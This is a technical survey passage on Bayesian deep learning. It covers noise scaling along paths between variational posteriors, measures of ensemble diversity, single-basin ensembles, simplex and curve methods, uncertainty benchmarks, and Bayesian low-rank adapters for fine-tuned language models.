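For trained networks, Ryum and Kang derived an exact formula for the factor $Q$ by which the gain falls:

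$$Q = \frac{2\Gamma}{1+\eta}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the factor by which the gain of the two endpoint matrices falls, on average, when they receive the midpoint input instead of their own. $\eta$ measures how well the two outputs align, from 0 when they are orthogonal to 1 when they are identical. In the example, each matrix uses half of the midpoint input, so $\Gamma = 2$. The outputs are orthogonal, so $\eta = 0$ and $Q = 4$.

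The next table gives medians over 20 hidden layers and three pairs of posteriors.

| Width | $\Gamma$ | $\eta$ | Increase in squared noise relative to squared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.44 | 0.02 | 2.75 times |
| 8 times | 1.86 | 0.00 | 3.72 times |
| 16 times | 1.95 | 0.00 | 3.94 times |
| 32 times | 1.91 | 0.00 | 3.81 times |

Averaging two nearly orthogonal outputs reduces the signal by about a factor of two at every width. The rest of the reduction grows with width because each network's weights respond less to the other's signals, which also allows the mean networks to be connected. Normalization layers and temperature scaling can compensate for a weak signal in the mean network, but in a sampled network they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

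Ryum and Kang checked the explanation by doubling the standard deviations at the ends of the path, which quadruples the squared noise there. At 32 times the usual width, this reduced accuracy about as much as the original noise did at the midpoint. At 16 times, accuracy still fell about 15 percentage points more at the midpoint than at the ends, so the noise within individual layers does not fully explain the result. They suggest that smaller networks are less tolerant of noise carried over from earlier layers.

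The formula also fits the small barriers that Rossi and colleagues found after matching. If matching makes the networks nearly identical, $\Gamma$ and $\eta$ are both close to one, the gain hardly changes, and the noise does not grow relative to the signal.

### Shrinking the noise between the endpoints

Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint cuts the squared noise to a quarter, which cancels the increase. Ryum and Kang extended this correction to the whole path by multiplying all the standard deviations by

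$$c(t) = 1 - 2t(1-t).$$

This is the only quadratic that equals one at both ends and one half in the middle, so the original posteriors do not change. In the ideal case, they proved that the relative noise never rises above its level at the ends. The first hidden layer is the hardest case. Its gain at position $t$ is a fraction

$$L(t) = \frac{(1-t)^4 + t^4}{(1-t)^2 + t^2}$$

of its value at the ends. The scaling multiplies the squared noise by $c(t)^2$, so the relative noise changes by a factor of $c(t)^2 / L(t)$. With $s = t(1-t)$,

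$$L(t) - c(t)^2 = \frac{2s(1-s)(1-4s)}{1-2s},$$

which is never negative because $s$ is at most one quarter. At $t = 0.25$, for example, the relative noise would be 1.95 times its endpoint level without the correction, and it is 0.76 times that level with it. Deeper layers lose less gain away from the midpoint, so the same scaling is enough for them too.

In the experiments, the scaling removed most of the temperature-scaled barrier of the Bayesian average and lowered it for every pair at 16 and 32 times the usual width. Without temperature scaling, the average barrier fell from 1.660 to 0.904 at 16 times the width and from 1.594 to 0.723 at 32 times. The remaining barrier was still higher than that of the mean network.

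A lower barrier is to be expected, since shrinking the standard deviations to zero would leave only the well-connected mean network. The theory adds a prediction of how much shrinking is needed. The result may help people who merge Bayesian networks by averaging their parameters, but it doesn't show that the narrower distributions approximate the posterior better. The narrower distributions also no longer follow the Wasserstein geodesic.

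The experiments cover one architecture, one dataset and three pairs per width. A variant with batch normalization gave a similar result at widths up to eight times the usual one. In this variant, the Bayesian average stayed near chance accuracy at the midpoint while the mean network improved, even though Ryum and Kang recomputed the normalization averages for every sampled network.

The fitted standard deviations are a more serious limitation. In the wide networks, their median was about 0.026 in every hidden layer. In two control runs at 16 times the usual width, the median was within 0.1% of the value that training on the prior term alone would have produced. All the standard deviations started at 0.01, and the prior's was 0.1, so the noise level probably depended mostly on how long training lasted. A method that fits each weight's uncertainty to the data could give the Bayesian average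 a very different barrier.

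## Whether one connected region holds enough variety

Averaging predictions helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Low-loss paths connect separately trained networks, so the members of a deep ensemble lie in one connected region. That region therefore holds at least as much variety as the ensemble. The practical question is whether a sampler can find that variety without training every network from scratch.

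### Measuring how much functions differ

The simplest measure of variety is the disagreement rate, the share of test inputs on which two networks predict different labels. Inaccurate networks disagree more often simply because they make more mistakes. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) therefore divided the disagreement rate by the sampled network's error rate.

They also derived two reference values for judging a disagreement rate. Let a reference network have accuracy $a^*$ and a sampled network accuracy $a$, on a problem with $C$ classes. If the two networks' predictions are unrelated apart from their accuracy, they disagree on a share

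$$a^*(1-a) + a(1-a^*) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the inputs. The last term covers inputs that both get wrong in different ways. If the sampled network merely copies the reference and changes some labels at random, the share is

$$\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}.$$

With ten classes, $a^* = 0.9$ and $a = 0.8$, unrelated networks disagree on 27.8% of inputs, and a noisy copy disagrees with its original on 11.3%. A sampled network with disagreement close to 11.3% adds little except noise. Disagreement can also exceed 27.8%, since two networks that never err on the same input would disagree on 30%.

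The disagreement rate ignores confidence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares whole predicted distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with their average $\bar p$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = H(\bar p) - \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when a distribution spreads over many labels. Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 in a two-class problem. They agree on the label, but their divergence is 0.063. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 they disagree on the label, and the divergence is only 0.0002. The same quantity also goes by the name of mutual information, and many methods use it as the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right network.

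Distance in weight space is a poor substitute for either measure. The table shows three versions of the small network $f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 x)$.

| Network | $(u_1, u_2)$ | $(v_1, v_2)$ | Distance from $A$ | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | $f(x) = x$ |
| $B$ | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 4 | $f(x) = x$ |
| $C$ | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | $f(x) = 0$ |

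Network $B$ is $A$ with its neurons swapped. The two have exactly opposite weight vectors but make identical predictions, while $C$ is only half as far from $A$ as $B$ is and outputs zero everywhere. In large networks, too, very different weights can produce the same predictions. Fort and colleagues found that separately trained networks have almost orthogonal weight vectors, but randomly reordering the neurons of one wide network would also produce a nearly orthogonal copy, with identical predictions.

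### Samples around one finished solution

Fort and colleagues compared separately trained networks with four inexpensive ways of sampling near a single solution:

- moving the weights in a random direction;
- dropout, which switches off random neurons;
- drawing each weight from its own Gaussian, fitted to recent SGD positions;
- drawing from a Gaussian over the leading principal components of those positions.

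The CIFAR-10 experiments used two plain convolutional networks, with accuracies of 64% and 71%, and a ResNet-20 with 90%. The sampled networks could lie far from the original solution in weight space, but their predictions stayed similar to those of the original. Separately trained networks disagreed more than sampled networks of the same accuracy. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

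They also ran CIFAR-10-trained networks on images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is correct for these images, so the members of a good ensemble should disagree about them. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence among networks from each source.

| Source of the networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
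| Saved points from one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian over five principal components | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | 0.034 |

Separate runs diverged about 2.5 times as much as the best local method and 11 times as much as the worst. (The paper's formula sums over networks where its text speaks of an average, but this does not affect the ratios.)

Much of the disagreement among local samples may also do little to improve accuracy. Fort and colleagues fitted a model to samples from a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 in which correct predictions change with probability $p$ and incorrect ones with probability $p^{0.22}$. If 5% of the correct predictions change, about 52% of the incorrect ones do. For a reference network with 70% accuracy, more than 80% of the changes would then be on images it already misclassifies. With 100 classes, a random change to an incorrect prediction rarely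 corrects it.

A sampler designed to travel further produced more variety. It raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles so that it can leave one solution and settle near another. But when Fort and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-18 for three cycles of 50 epochs, the networks from different cycles still varied less than separately trained ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The shared starting weights are a likely reason, because in another experiment varying the starting weights added more variety than varying the order of the training data.

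Sampling around each of several separate solutions gave better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than sampling around one solution or combining the separate solutions without local sampling, in line with the MultiSWAG results.

These experiments have shaped how researchers explain deep ensembles. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, attributes the success of ensembles to members that reach distinct modes separated by high-loss barriers. But those barriers lie on the straight lines between modes, and curved paths avoid them. Fort and colleagues measured the variety that a few local methods find near a finished solution, and the whole connected region may contain much more.

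### Ensembles confined to one basin

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested how well an ensemble can perform if straight low-loss lines must connect all its members. They call such a set a connected ensemble and say its members lie in the same basin, the region of low loss around a solution. This condition is much stricter than connection by curves.

To check the condition for members $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, they drew random averaging weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to one and computed

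$$q = \mathrm{Acc}\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathrm{Acc}(\theta_i).$$

When $q$ is near zero or above, the averaged network is at least about as accurate as the members. For a deep ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100, $q$ averaged −68 percentage points over 50 draws.

Reordering neurons would be the ideal way to bring a deep ensemble into one basin, because it leaves every prediction unchanged. Lion and colleagues used Ainsworth and colleagues' algorithm to match each network's neurons to those of the first, but this improved $q$ on CIFAR-100 only to −45 points. A version that matched all five networks to one another reached −41. On CIFAR-10, that version improved $q$ from −72 to −15, but the networks were still far from sharing a single basin.

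Methods that stay in one basin worked better. One trains a network to completion, then continues training at a constant learning rate and saves a copy at long intervals. Another trains a single network for part of the schedule, 40 of 190 epochs on CIFAR-100, then trains five copies of it to completion, each with a different data order. Both methods had the same training budget as a deep ensemble.

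The most elaborate method uses distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's predicted probabilities:

1. Train five networks separately.
2. Go back to the first network as it was early in training, at epoch 40 on CIFAR-100.
3. Make a copy for another member $j$ and train it to minimise

$$(1-\beta)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_j^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_\theta^{(\tau)}\big) - \beta \log p_\theta(y),$$

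averaged over the training images, where $p^{(\tau)}$ is a prediction softened by dividing the logits by $\tau = 3$, and $\beta = 0.2$.

4. Repeat step 3 for the remaining members.

Each copy starts from the first network's early weights and learns to behave like a network from another basin. The copies all end up in the same basin, with $q$ between −1.4 and 0.4 points. The next table gives test accuracy for ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks.

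| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs (deep ensemble) | 94.43% | 78.15% | 62.85% |
| One run, constant learning rate | 94.00% | 74.95% | 58.36% |
| Copies split early in training | 94.17% | 75.92% | 59.83% |
| Copies distilled from separate runs | 94.46% | 77.56% | 62.61% |

Confining an ensemble to one basin hardly matters on CIFAR-10 but lowers performance by two to five points on the harder datasets. Distillation closes 74% of the gap between early-split copies and the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, and 92% on TinyImageNet. For small vision transformers trained from scratch, it closes 43% of the gap on CIFAR-100 and 62% on TinyImageNet. The distilled ResNet-20 ensembles were also about as robust as deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

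Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains ensembles almost as good as those drawn from several basins, but that these ensembles are hard to find without using information from the other basins. Their data support this for accuracy, but less strongly for variety, because distillation also improved the individual networks. The next table separates the effect of variety from that of better individual networks for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100.

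| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 |
| Separate runs, with distillation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 |
| One basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 |
| One basin, with distillation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 |

Within one basin, distillation raised the accuracy of the average member by 1.8 points and slightly reduced the gain from averaging. The pattern was the same on TinyImageNet, where the gain from averaging fell from 4.03 points to 3.92. The two distilled ensembles have about equally accurate members, but the ensemble from separate runs still gains a point more from averaging than the one from a single basin.

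Lion and colleagues argue that better individual networks cannot explain the improvement, since distillation barely helped the deep ensemble. But distillation could have made the deep ensemble's members more accurate and less varied, leaving its overall performance almost unchanged. Distilling all the copies from a single teacher would show how much the different teachers contribute.

Their other measurements suggest a trade-off between connectedness and variety. The later the copies split, the better connected they were and the lower the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The timing of the split helps reconcile the study with that of Fort and colleagues, whose samplers started from a finished solution. A network that splits off early can still learn different features, while small random changes to a finished network mostly disturb what it has learned. The basin may therefore contain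 useful networks that sampling methods that use little compute do not find. Distillation does not solve this practical problem because it requires a complete deep ensemble first, and Lion and colleagues offer it only as a proof that such networks exist.

### Variety along curves and inside simplexes

Curved paths provide more direct evidence. Fort and colleagues built a low-loss path between two separately trained networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, while the predictions changed from resembling one network's to resembling the other's. A connected region can thus contain clearly different functions with similar accuracy.

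Networks along a low-loss curve can differ enough to make averaging their predictions useful. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a curve with those of another network on the curve. The pair's error began to fall when the second network was only about a tenth of the way along. Trivial curves that they built from symmetries such as rescaling did not bring the same benefit, so low loss along a curve is not enough. Fast geometric ensembling, which uses a cyclical learning rate to collect varied networks near one solution, lowered the ImageNet error of an already trained ResNet-50 by 0.56 percentage points in five epochs.

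The lines of Wortsman and colleagues are strong evidence that networks in one basin can differ enough to form a good ensemble. The training objective pushed the ends of each line apart, and an ensemble of the two ends could match an ensemble of two separate networks without a teacher from another basin. A variant with separate averaging weights for each layer had more accurate midpoints but less accurate ensembles, which suggests that making the whole line easier to average can reduce the variety at its ends. This evidence is for pairs of networks, and larger simplexes did not produce better ensembles when sampled uniformly.

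In the two-spirals experiment of Benton and colleagues, networks from one low-loss tetrahedron had visibly different decision boundaries, which shows that moving through a simplex can change the function. The experiment does not show how much the function changes, because it compares two pictures without measuring divergence or including separately trained networks.

On real images, ESPRO's separate simplexes improved on deep ensembles, while simplexes that join several solutions made weak ensembles. Among the joining simplexes, those with the fewest solutions and connecting points generally did best, though the differences were small. Sampling uniformly from more of the connected region did not add useful variety.

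Long Markov chains are the best evidence that varied solutions can be reached from inside the region. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, one Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain was more accurate than 50 separately trained networks, but it needed 20 million passes through the training data. The methods that find variety either use a great deal of computation or push networks apart during training, while adding random noise around a finished solution does neither.

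### Current benchmarks

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use a common software library to benchmark 23 ways of estimating uncertainty. One task is to detect unfamiliar images. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives selected results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "Near" unfamiliar images resemble the training data, and "far" ones are very different from it.

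| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

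The credal wrapper is also an ensemble method, but it gives a range of probabilities for each class instead of averaging the members' predictions. On CIFAR-10, both ensemble methods clearly beat the approximations around one solution. On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation does as well as the deep ensemble.

The training procedure may explain part of this difference. The ResNet-18 networks start from random weights, while the ResNet-50 setup starts from standard pretrained ImageNet weights and trains for 20 more epochs. If all the ensemble members start from the same pretrained weights, they may make much more similar predictions than separately trained networks, and the ImageNet comparison would be weak evidence of how much several independent solutions can add.

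In selective prediction, the network makes no prediction on the inputs where it is least certain, and the score is its accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. On ImageNet, the deep ensemble scored highest at 0.935, compared with 0.927 for one network and 0.916 for the Laplace approximation. Hofman and colleagues found no single best method across tasks but recommend deep ensembles for consistently good results. When computation is limited, they suggest deep deterministic uncertainty, which needs only one slightly modified network and scored 0.899 on near images for CIFAR-10.

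Ensembles also did well in active learning, where a model's predictions determine which images people label next. On CIFAR-10, however, most of their advantage came from better predictions. Ensembles trained on randomly chosen images did as well as a single network trained on the images for which its top two class scores were closest.

The benchmark results also depend strongly on the measure of disagreement. Hofman and colleagues repeated the detection task with three measures: the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average squared difference between the members' probabilities and their mean, and a label-based measure. The label-based measure depends on the probability each member gives its most probable label, and is zero whenever that label is the same for all members. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data for CIFAR-10 networks, switching from the divergence to the label-based measure lowered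 the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.799 for the deep ensemble, from 0.868 to 0.689 for the Laplace approximation and from 0.838 to 0.608 for dropout.

The choice of measure can also change which method ranks higher. On NINCO, a set of images that contain no ImageNet class, the Laplace approximation beat the deep ensemble 0.870 to 0.849 with the divergence but lost 0.758 to 0.787 with squared differences. A claim that one method captures more uncertainty than another is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

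The tables of detection and selective-prediction scores do not include SWAG, simplex or tunnel methods, or Markov chain samplers. The three main tasks also do not test calibration on corrupted images, where averaging over a low-loss region has had some of its best and worst results.

### Fine-tuned language models

Large language models make separate training runs from random starts impractical, so Bayesian methods usually work on the adapters that low-rank adaptation adds to a pretrained model. Several of these methods describe only the surroundings of one adapter. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses three such methods as points of comparison:

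- Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian to the curvature around a finished adapter.
- BLoB learns the mean and variance of a Gaussian over one of the adapter's matrices during fine-tuning.
- Training-Free Bayesianization adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter and searches for an acceptable noise level.

The main attraction is the modest computation. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports 1.23 times the training time of an ordinary adapter and almost no extra memory, against three times the time and memory for an ensemble of three. Averaging four samples makes each prediction take about 2.8 times as long. The memory comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles, because all the adapters can share one frozen model and an ordinary adapter here has only about 4.5 million parameters. Training them one after another also needs no more peak memory than training one.

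A more serious problem is that ensembling adapters seems to help little. Dold and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which variational methods around a single adapter outperformed deep ensembles of adapters. The opposite usually happens with networks trained from scratch. This may be because all the adapters start from the same pretrained model, which already determines most of what the network computes.

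A high loss barrier can separate two adapters that compute the same function, so the barriers that Dold and colleagues found between separately fine-tuned adapters do not prove that those adapters compute different functions. An adapter changes a weight matrix by the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so the adapters $(B, A)$ and $(-B, -A)$ give the same network. Halfway between them, both matrices are zero, and the model loses everything it learned in fine-tuning.

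The curves of Dold and colleagues are so far the closest thing to a low-loss manifold for a large language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about school science, reading and common sense. In the version with free control points, every control point starts with $B = 0$, so the whole curve starts as the pretrained model. This version takes as much memory as an ensemble with one adapter per control point, but each training step updates all the control points that shape the sampled part of the curve. In the version that joins separately fine-tuned adapters, those adapters stay fixed, and only the control points between them start with $B = 0$ and are trained. Weight noise and a reward for disagreement increased the variety along the curves.

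They chose this model size partly because larger models already answer such questions confidently, which leaves little uncertainty about the adapter to measure. Any benefit on these benchmarks may therefore shrink as models improve, although harder tasks could bring it back. Answers to short questions also provide little evidence about uncertainty in long generated texts.

Simplex and tunnel methods have been tested much less on large models. Benton and colleagues tested ESPRO on image classifiers for the two CIFAR datasets. The largest was a pretrained vision transformer, which benefited little from ESPRO. Dold and colleagues tested the full tunnel, which includes perpendicular directions, on small regression networks and MNIST, but left those directions out of their language-model curves. Neither group compared its method with deep ensembles on ImageNet or reported results for simplexes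 or the full tunnel on a language model.
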